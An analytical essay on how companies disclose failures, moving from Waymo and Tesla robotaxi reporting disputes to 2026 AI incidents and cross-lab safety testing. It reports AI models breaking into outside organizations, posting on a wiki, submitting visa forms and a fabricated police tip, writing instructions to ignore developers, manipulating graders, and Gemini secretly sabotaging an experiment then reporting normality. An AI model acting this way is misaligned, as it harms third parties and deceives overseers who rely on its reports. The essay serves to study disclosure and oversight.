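Waymo has made transparency part of its case against competitors. At a conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, which companies were making roads safer. She replied that she couldn't say because "they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets" (O'Kane, 2025, *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says*). She named no company, but argued that any operator that wasn't transparent was failing to do what was necessary to earn its place (*Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*).

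Four days later Waymo took a similar argument to the CPUC, which was revising its rules for robotaxis. It proposed that companies carrying passengers in Level 2 cars file the same kind of quarterly reports as some autonomous-vehicle operators. This would have covered Tesla's California service, which has a human driver in every car. Tesla replied that the reports would give the commission "voluminous data of little value", and that the commission could consult the federal crash reports instead. At the time, Tesla was still redacting the narratives in the public versions of those reports. Hawkins reports in *Trump updates Biden’s robo-car crash reporting rule to benefit Tesla* that the federal government had also stopped requiring companies to report some Level 2 crashes.

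Waymo's problems during a San Francisco power failure soon gave Tesla an opportunity too. The failure, on 20 December 2025, affected nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. That evening they sent more requests than the staff could answer promptly, and some cars remained stopped at intersections.

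At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo claimed that its data on the stoppages were confidential. Three days later, the judge overseeing the proceeding required companies to support such claims with a motion and a declaration (Mason, 2026, *E-mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-mail Ruling*). On 30 January, Waymo (2026) said it was releasing the information voluntarily. Its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, and in more than 96% of cases they had then continued driving themselves. Waymo reserved the right to claim confidentiality for such data in future.

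The commission had also asked how long the stoppages lasted before anyone took corrective action, and whether the stopped cars had passengers. Waymo answered the regulator only in part, explaining when the requests began to pile up and when it suspended service, but not how long individual cars had blocked the road or how many had people inside.

Two weeks later Tesla (2026) used it against Waymo. Tesla told the commission that Waymo had "conceded" that the requests exceeded its staff's capacity, and that Tesla's own cars had completed every ride that day without interruption. The comparison was unfair, since Tesla's cars had human drivers who could see that the lights were out. But it shows how a rival can reduce the reward for candor, because a clearer explanation of a failure gives competitors more material to use.

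Waymo also asked the commission to stop companies from advertising Level 2 services as "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla answered that existing laws against misleading advertising were enough and that the DMV could enforce them. When Tesla first made this argument, it was already in trouble with the DMV over its self-driving claims (Electrek, 2025).

Waymo's campaign does not seem to have changed what Tesla must report in California. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026), a commission official confirmed in March 2026 that Tesla's service was not subject to the reporting requirements for autonomous vehicles. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), which a commissioner proposed in September, covers several other questions in the proceeding but not the dispute over Level 2 reporting and marketing.

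Neither company revealed an incident that the public didn't already know about. People in San Francisco could see the stalled Waymos. Robotaxi companies can also watch each other's cars on the street, but they can't see each other's logs, which was Waymo's complaint about its competitors.

### Disclosure when the numbers are good

Waymo publishes its safety results and encourages people to wonder about competitors that don't, as unraveling would predict of the company with the best record. Mawakana's remark is nearly a statement of that theory. Waymo's disclosure is real and has informed the public, but we can infer little from it about what a company with bad numbers would do.

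Waymo is less open with information that is less flattering or more useful to competitors. In October 2021 the DMV told Waymo that somebody had asked to see the company's application for a permit to deploy driverless cars. The DMV let Waymo black out anything Waymo considered a trade secret, and the company blacked out some of the DMV's questions along with its own answers, according to Engadget's *Waymo sues to keep autonomous vehicle emergency protocols secret*. When the requester objected, the DMV invited Waymo to go to court, according to Kennedy's law journal post. Waymo sued in January 2022.

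The disputed material included descriptions of crashes and emergency procedures. Waymo argued that it would lose out to other driverless car companies if the full application became public, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Sues State DMV To Keep Robotaxi Safety Details Secret*. It also warned of "a chilling effect across the industry" (Los Angeles Times, 2022). A Sacramento court ruled in Waymo's favor in February 2022 (The Next Web, 2022).

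Waymo said it wanted secrecy to protect its technology from competitors, and a permit application may well contain details that a rival could copy. But a company could give the same reason for withholding a crash description that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell the difference when the text is blacked out. Tesla gave much the same reason for redacting its crash narratives, several of which turned out to describe other vehicles bumping into stationary Teslas.

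Waymo's case can't show whether a company with a poor record would disclose its crashes. Tesla's comes closer, because outsiders thought its robotaxi record was poor and it eventually published the details anyway. But the companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of a good or bad record. Tesla sells cars to the public and faces lawsuits like the Benavides case, so it has more reason to worry that a crash narrative will be read out in court. Waymo depends on autonomous-vehicle permits, so it has more reason to keep California's regulators satisfied.

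Waymo sometimes wants more disclosure from competitors than from itself. In its January 2026 filing, it asked for new notice and consent rules for Level 2 services but opposed a requirement to disclose publicly each change in the conditions under which its own cars may drive. Waymo said the DMV already posted a description on its website.

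## What AI developers disclosed in 2026, and what prompted them

Most of the incidents that AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026 happened during training and testing, out of public view. Developers could realistically have kept several of them quiet, so those incidents are better evidence than robotaxi crashes of what a company does when it can choose whether to disclose.

### A victim goes first

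Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its production systems in the week of 13 July and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and the company had notified law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model the agent used, but thought it could be either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable model without restrictions. It did not suggest that a developer might have lost control of its own test.

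OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. It wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which may be accurate but leaves out the order of events. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI realized what its models had done only after the victim had gone public. The dates support this, but they don't show whether OpenAI would have identified Hugging Face as the victim without the announcement.

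OpenAI told the public quickly, within about a day of making the connection. But Hugging Face had brought in forensic specialists and gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that somebody would identify the source. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done about a break-in that nobody had noticed.

OpenAI also used the post to promote its technology. It described the break-in as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Developers compete on capability as well as safety, so an incident that makes a company look less safe may still impress some customers with what its models can do. If so, disclosing this kind of incident would hurt a company less than disclosing, for example, that its robotaxi had dragged someone.

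OpenAI released details slowly. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the break-in, according to Fortune (2026), and the next day a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date. When Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post, according to a later Fortune article (2026). In one of them OpenAI mentioned, in parentheses, "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations". OpenAI gave neither the dates of these separate incidents nor the services involved.

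The full report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first admission, and was much less flattering. A team inside OpenAI had already seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. At Cruise, too, some employees had important facts before the people who needed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, published their own findings the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had announced that arrangement in July, while researchers and executives across the industry were pressing it for details.

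### Three more disclosures in a week

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three break-ins by the next. Six days later, it disclosed them publicly and urged other developers to check their own logs. The two affected organizations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing, so this is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer disclosing break-ins that might otherwise have stayed secret.

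Others outside Anthropic also knew, however. Irregular, the testing partner whose environments the models had been using, helped with the review, and Anthropic warned the victims so that they could repair the damage. Any of them could have made this public. Anthropic could have reduced that risk only by not warning the victims, and being caught doing that would have been far worse.

OpenAI's announcement may have affected Anthropic's decision in three ways. It showed Anthropic what to look for. It made reporters and lawmakers more likely to ask whether other developers had the same problem, which raised the chance of discovery. It also gave Anthropic a case to compare itself with favorably, which made disclosure less damaging. Only this last effect depends on rivalry over safety. The list of differences at the end of Anthropic's post suggests that the company had the comparison in mind, but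 a university laboratory that read the same news would have had the same reason to search its logs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no model to sell, offers a rough comparison. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during one of its tests. Cyber Daily, a trade publication, reports that the institute discovered the activity on 28 July, began investigating within an hour and published on 4 August. It had counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to a technical paper quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

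AISI took seven days from discovery to publication, and Anthropic took six. One case each is weak evidence, but there is no sign here that advertising safety slowed Anthropic down.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for much of what AISI found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. Anthropic published that analysis on 23 October, eleven weeks after AISI made the incident public.

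On 5 August, Meta confirmed its own break-in after a press report revealed it. Six days earlier, Anthropic had asked other developers to search their logs, but it is unclear whether Meta found the incident that way.

### How Anthropic's first account held up

Six weeks after its first post, Anthropic published a longer analysis that withdrew parts of that post. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model act as its developer intends. It reasoned that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" and attributed the behavior to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness.

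Anthropic also re-ran the model that had stopped its attack on realizing the target was real. When restarted from various points in the same episode, the model usually continued the attack, so the stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Anthropic had earlier cited four differences between its case and OpenAI's, including this stop and the models' belief that they were in a simulation.

The damage was also worse than Anthropic first reported. In July, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from one company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

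Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. That is a reasonable trade-off, and the company published the corrections itself. But every correction went against Anthropic, so the July account had made the company look better than it should have. A developer that advertises safety may give itself the benefit of the doubt in a first draft without deliberately hiding anything. The pattern could also have arisen without such bias, because investigators tend to find more damage the longer they look.

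The September analysis still contained comparisons, though Anthropic named no company in them. Anthropic stressed that each incident involved a single copy of Claude and that no copy had tried to coordinate with others or conceal evidence. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had described how its own agents coordinated in what some of them called a "swarm".

Anthropic also used the September analysis to disclose the fourth break-in, from January. Staff found the transcripts of it while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently, SecurityWeek reports. The company's own search had missed the incident. A much wider scan afterward found no other cases as serious.

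US congressman Greg Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had observed anomalous activity before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. Anthropic had written in July that neither company knew of the faulty internet connection until the review. That doesn't rule out that someone saw odd network traffic and failed to recognize what it meant.

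Casar also noted in the letter that OpenAI had published its full technical report and quarantined the model at the center of its incident, and asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs. A rival's fuller disclosure can thus put pressure on a company even if the rival never mentions the company.

### The German wiki

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters also covered the episode. OpenAI had reportedly known about it for weeks. On 5 September, the company acknowledged that it had not told the public.

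OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to disclose the wiki in its post of 26 August. It discussed at length how agents had left messages for each other in places they were not supposed to use, but did not mention the wiki. If OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks, the post was a partial disclosure.

In its defense, OpenAI said that the break-in at Hugging Face had security consequences for another company, while the wiki posts had looked like a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI also argued that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behavior. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines, but concedes that those reports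 go to regulators, not to the public.

The distinction is fair in terms of harm, since filling a dormant wiki with messages is much less serious than stealing credentials. But the agents had written to somebody else's website without OpenAI intending it, which is an incident under any definition that includes AI systems acting outside their limits. Treating it as research meant that nobody expected it to be published promptly. A company can leave an incident undisclosed in this way without ever deciding to hide it.

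Staying silent was a bad risk, as it had been for Cruise, because the evidence was on a public website, where outsiders eventually read it. Safety competition seems to have done little to make OpenAI disclose first, even though its main competitor had published its own failures over the summer.

### Deadlines for disclosure

Eleven days after it admitted the wiki incident, OpenAI published the disclosure framework it had promised, along with six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them. In one, a model wrote instructions into its own summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public software code for exposed access keys and invented earnings data when it couldn't retrieve the real figures. Models had also tried to conceal mistakes during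 training, exchanged answers between training tasks that should have been separate, and uploaded files to public hosting services. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams will review it. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations will take longer, and Fried and Sabin mention no fixed limit for them. If the reviewers overrule an employee who wants an incident disclosed, the employee can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI also says the framework favors transparency when an incident's significance is uncertain, the situation it had faced with the wiki.

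Missing a deadline would now break a public promise, so the framework probably raises OpenAI's concealment penalty. The framework is weakest for incidents that affect outsiders, because complex cases involving third parties will generally go on the slowest track, and security or legal obligations can delay the details further. These delays have a good reason, since publishing a flaw before the victim has fixed it can help attackers. But the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki posts both involved third parties, so the six- and 12-day deadlines might not have applied to either of the incidents that led OpenAI to set them.

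Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, also presents the disclosure as a move toward transparency. The disclosure was voluntary in that nobody had already exposed those six cases. But OpenAI had promised the framework the day after researchers exposed the wiki posts, and publishing new disclosure rules without any incidents to report would have looked odd.

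Anthropic had announced a similar plan on 9 September, promising a regular process with clear criteria for what it would report and when. Two rivals had therefore committed to routine reporting within two weeks of each other. The timing is consistent with the race to the top that Anthropic says it wants to start, and also with a simpler explanation, that each company had just had to admit its earlier disclosures were incomplete. Competition might still explain why neither wanted to be the one without a reporting process, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it did.

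Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Axios ran the headline "Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents". Security teams use "incident" for anything from a suspicious login to a theft, so most of these may not be incidents in the sense used here. But even a small fraction of them would far outnumber the cases developers had described publicly.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

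Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious cases. Claude models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on an outside server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. The forms included 20 applications for US visas, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department had processed none of them by the time they came to light.

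In another form submission, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip containing an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved homicide. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until the company found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation, but that they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

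Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another 11 to disclose it publicly. The company's scan of 481 million transcripts had not found the tip, perhaps because Anthropic was looking for break-ins. Most of the visa applications were submitted after Anthropic had disclosed its first three incidents and told the public it was tightening its controls.

Anthropic could have argued that no incident had occurred. It had told Claude not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms, and it considered these actions significantly less severe than the break-ins. It published them anyway, the opposite of OpenAI's initial response to the wiki. But Anthropic had already briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, so the cases were unlikely to stay secret for long. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting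 mandate* that the administration then made such reporting mandatory. This will make it harder to attribute later disclosures to competition.

Anthropic has also disclosed failures in its periodic risk reports. In one, it corrected an earlier report and revealed that contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the flaw from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it the same day. This was a security breach rather than an AI incident because people, not a model, broke the rules.

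### Counting the triggers

The table lists the main incidents, with follow-up reports left out.

| Event | When it happened | Detection | Public disclosure | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July by OpenAI | 21 July | Victim |
| Claude models break into three organizations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Rival's disclosure |
| AI agents act against outsiders in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August, by AISI | AISI's own initiative |
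| Meta model breaks into a company | By August | By 5 August | 5 August | Press |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | Before September | Reportedly weeks before disclosure | 5 September | Outside researchers |
| Claude model carries out a fourth break-in | January | August | 9 September | Own initiative |
| OpenAI models misbehave in six cases | From October 2025 | By September | 16 September | Own initiative |
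| Claude models submit 20 visa applications | May and August | By October | 9 October | Own initiative |
| Claude model sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Own initiative |

Developers made seven announcements, counting one for Anthropic, which disclosed the visa applications and the police tip together. The count excludes AISI, which is not a developer. A victim, a rival's disclosure, the press and outside researchers each prompted one of the first four announcements. Developers made the last three on their own initiative.

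Counting incidents instead is more favorable to developers. They disclosed six after an outside prompt, including Anthropic's first three, and at least nine on their own initiative, counting the visa applications as one incident.

The result also depends on what "own initiative" means. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing for an outside review, OpenAI published its six cases after the embarrassment over the wiki, and Anthropic's October report came after months of scrutiny. If an announcement counts as self-initiated only when no outside event led up to it, the number of self-initiated announcements falls from three out of seven to zero. No company's first announcement was self-initiated under either definition. OpenAI's followed a victim's notice, Anthropic's followed a rival's, and Meta's followed a press report.

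The incidents that developers announced themselves also tended to be milder, with Anthropic's fourth break-in the main exception. Most of the others involved models cheating, concealing mistakes or filling in forms. Disclosing these probably damages a company less than disclosing a break-in, and may even help it look open. OpenAI's six cases fit the theory that bad news elsewhere prompts companies to disclose incidents they had been withholding, provided that OpenAI already knew of some of them before the summer.

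In several cases, most of the delay came before the company knew what had happened. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January break-in and ten weeks to notice the police tip, then published each within weeks. Searching its logs sooner would therefore have sped up Anthropic's disclosures more than a greater willingness to publish. Competition may have helped, since a rival's announcement prompted the first search. OpenAI's delay over the wiki was different, because the company reportedly knew and waited to disclose it.

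Developers sometimes disclose serious incidents that the victims haven't noticed, as Anthropic did in July. But a reputation for safety doesn't reliably make a developer go first, since the first announcements in this count all came after somebody else had acted.

The table can't show what share of incidents developers disclose, because it leaves out the ones they kept secret. It lists six incidents that came out after an outside prompt and nine that developers chose to disclose, and it would look the same whether developers knew of 20 incidents in all or 200. If they knew of 20, they disclosed nine of the 14 that were left for them to decide about, or 64%. If they knew of 200, they disclosed nine of 194, or about 5%.

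Companies that didn't search for incidents also look better in the table. Anthropic is the disclosing company in four rows, partly because it scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A buyer who judged danger by the number of rows would be penalizing Anthropic for searching and publishing. Google DeepMind and xAI don't appear in any row, but that isn't evidence that they had fewer incidents or that they hid any.

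## Whether rival AI developers expose each other's failures

No competitor's accusation preceded the disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made in the summer of 2026, although the case for safety competition depends on rivals finding and publishing each other's failures.

### What rivals learn by testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer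 as many as 70% of the questions.

Anthropic's results were more alarming. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, o3 behaved best, but o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, and the help included detailed instructions on drug synthesis and biological weapons. Claude also had faults, regularly flattering users and sometimes confirming their delusions.

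Rivals can find serious flaws in each other's products, and OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to publish those they found. But they had agreed to do so together, so neither had to criticize the other first. The tests put models in artificial, deliberately difficult situations, and neither company revealed an incident. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that its newer model, GPT-5, had improved on several of them.

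The results were hard to compare even though OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that people had designed to trick particular models, so the test could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. A less friendly rival might not have looked for those mistakes, so buyers have some reason to distrust a competitor's test results.

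A developer can also make it harder for a competitor to test its models. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly. AINews reports that researchers at both companies still wanted to test future models together. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* suggested that the companies were close to agreeing on another round, but neither appears to have announced one since.

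Some testing goes ahead without a joint agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations run on models from six developers. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, and the lead author did the work in an Anthropic fellowship program. In one simulation, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, then reported that everything had gone normally.

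Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid an intervention, in one of 20 runs. Claude models also interfered but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

This is probably the closest that researchers at one frontier developer have come to exposing a competitor's failures without its help. But Lynch and colleagues stress that these were not real-world incidents. They also caution against using the results to rank models, because they had refined the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's output mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it is harder to predict what it would do in real work.

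### What only the logs show

A competitor would miss much of what the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in uncovered. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). They had to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. The researchers found that OpenAI's agents had kept coordinating after getting the answers they were looking for, and had turned to manipulating the system that would score them.

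A competitor could not have discovered this from outside, because the test involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Even with a released model, a tester can learn that it tends to cheat but not which companies it has already broken into.

In September, developers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, some of which came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). A rival that wanted to publicize the serious incidents could not tell which ones they were.

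### Accusations in public

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in July 2025. Its chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler on the social network X, and the company had then released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a report "reckless". They revealed no new incident, because Grok's posts were already notorious and the lack of a report was public. The criticism may still have had some effect, since xAI published a safety document for Grok 4 the following month.

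Barak also wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. If other researchers feel the same way, rivalry may discourage criticism from some of the people best able to make it.

In January 2026, Musk told people on X not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, in response to a post that linked the chatbot to nine deaths. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Tesla's Autopilot. Again, neither revealed a new incident, since lawsuits and news reports had already made both sets of deaths public. Competition was only one possible motive, as Musk had co-founded OpenAI and was suing it. But the exchange shows how quickly an accusation can bring one in return.

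Such attacks can draw attention to failures that people have forgotten or never heard of. They may increase the loss from a known incident (L in the decision rule), but they do little to increase the chance that anyone will discover a hidden one (p). Waymo's complaints about its competitors' secrecy also did little to make discovery more likely.

By September 2026, Axios was describing OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting for the "safety crown" while both prepared to go public. They competed mainly through announcements about their own products. OpenAI said it would initially limit its new model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic relaxed some of its safeguards after customers complained that its models refused too many requests. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an essay that the Hugging Face break-in was probably only the beginning of AI systems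 escaping human containment. OpenAI was using its own failure, rather than a competitor's, to sound serious about safety.

### The industry's shared reputation

A company may keep quiet about a competitor's failure because the news would hurt the whole industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found that when a US chemical company had an accident, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. An extreme case was the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Later that decade, US chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a joint program of safety and environmental standards. Barnett and King found that one company's accidents did less harm to the others after the program began.

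However, King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of Responsible Care improved their environmental performance no faster than other chemical companies. A joint program can therefore protect an industry's reputation without doing much about the failures that threaten it.

AI developers had a similar experience after the Hugging Face break-in. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how the incident raised worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can sometimes remove. The models that broke into Hugging Face were not open-weight, but critics expected open-weight models to catch up within months. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight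 models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

One developer's accident had put other companies' products at risk of a ban. Many of those companies joined together to defend their shared interest, and the developer responsible ended up on their side. This is weak evidence that they would hide a competitor's failure, since everyone already knew about this one, but it shows they had reason to fear another failure like it.

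A simple calculation shows when a company would do better to keep quiet. Suppose that a developer has 30% of a market worth $100 million, and that exposing a rival would raise its share to 35%. If the news shrinks the market by 10%, the developer's sales rise from $30 million to $31.5 million. If the news shrinks the market by 20%, they fall to $28 million. In general, a developer with a share s that stands to gain an extra share g should speak only if:

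fraction of the market lost < g/(s + g)

The cutoff is about 14% for this developer and 33% for one with 10% of the market and the same five points to gain. Small developers should therefore be more willing than large ones to attack. Musk's warning about ChatGPT fits this, since xAI had a much smaller chatbot business than OpenAI. Researchers at larger companies also criticized xAI, which doesn't fit, although they posted as individuals and criticized it for falling below other developers' standards. Such criticism may protect the rest of the industry by presenting the failure as one company's fault.

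The calculation leaves out retaliation, which would make silence more attractive. It also leaves out the possibility that openness would bring in cautious buyers, as in the earlier example of the two drug companies.

### Sharing failures in private

Developers can also tell each other about failures without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry nonprofit, has run a voluntary information-sharing agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon since March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses that attackers could exploit, threats against models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. These abilities include acting autonomously, so a break-in by a model during testing might qualify.

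Members of the Forum can use what they learn through it only for safety and security. A company that heard about a rival's failure this way could fix the same fault in its own systems but could not use the information to win customers. This restriction removes much of the reason developers are reluctant to confide in competitors. It presumably also stops members from exposing failures they learned about through the Forum.

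The Forum argues that near misses and minor events suit voluntary sharing better than mandatory reporting, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. That seems reasonable for near misses, because other developers may have more to learn from them than the public does. The argument is less convincing when an incident has injured somebody, because other developers can't warn a victim they don't know about.

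Outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few public details exist about how members share information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described one known use in April, reporting that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models. But it is easier for companies to share news of an attack by a common opponent than to admit their own mistakes.

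Felstead lists sharing incidents and near misses as a separate form of cooperation and argues that fear of antitrust law may deter it, even if the fear is unfounded. But on 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane compared this to the airline industry, where competitors have long helped each other with safety. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about subjects such as loss of control over AI systems.

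Private sharing would be a poor replacement for public exposure, because customers and injured parties would learn nothing from it. But rivals have rarely exposed each other's failures so far, so private sharing would have little to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic also both committed to regular public reports in September, while the cooperation Lehane described was under way.

Google's behavior is less reassuring. Three days after Lehane spoke, it confirmed that a Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Whether Google had already told OpenAI or Anthropic is unclear. If it had, they did not disclose the hacks, and if it hadn't, the cooperation left out one of the most relevant things Google knew.

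### Who exposes failures in practice

The previous section's table omits five cases that came to light in September and October, including Google's break-ins. Details of four come from Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), and those of the Canadian case come from ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

| Event | Who made it public |
|---|---|
| A Gemini model hacks three companies in May | Google, on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it |
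| An OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June | Australia's prime minister, on 24 September |
| OpenAI agents use US financial and census websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI, on 25 September, during its own review |
| Agents that appear to be OpenAI's try to hack a US Education Department website | Transluce, a research lab, on 25 September |
| Agents of uncertain origin try to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June | Transluce, by 10 October |

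No competitor revealed any of these five cases. A newspaper, a government and a research lab revealed four, and OpenAI disclosed the other. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the intrusion. In the Canadian case, Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled those of agents it had previously linked to the company. A competitor might have been less careful, and its commercial interest would have given people less reason to believe it.

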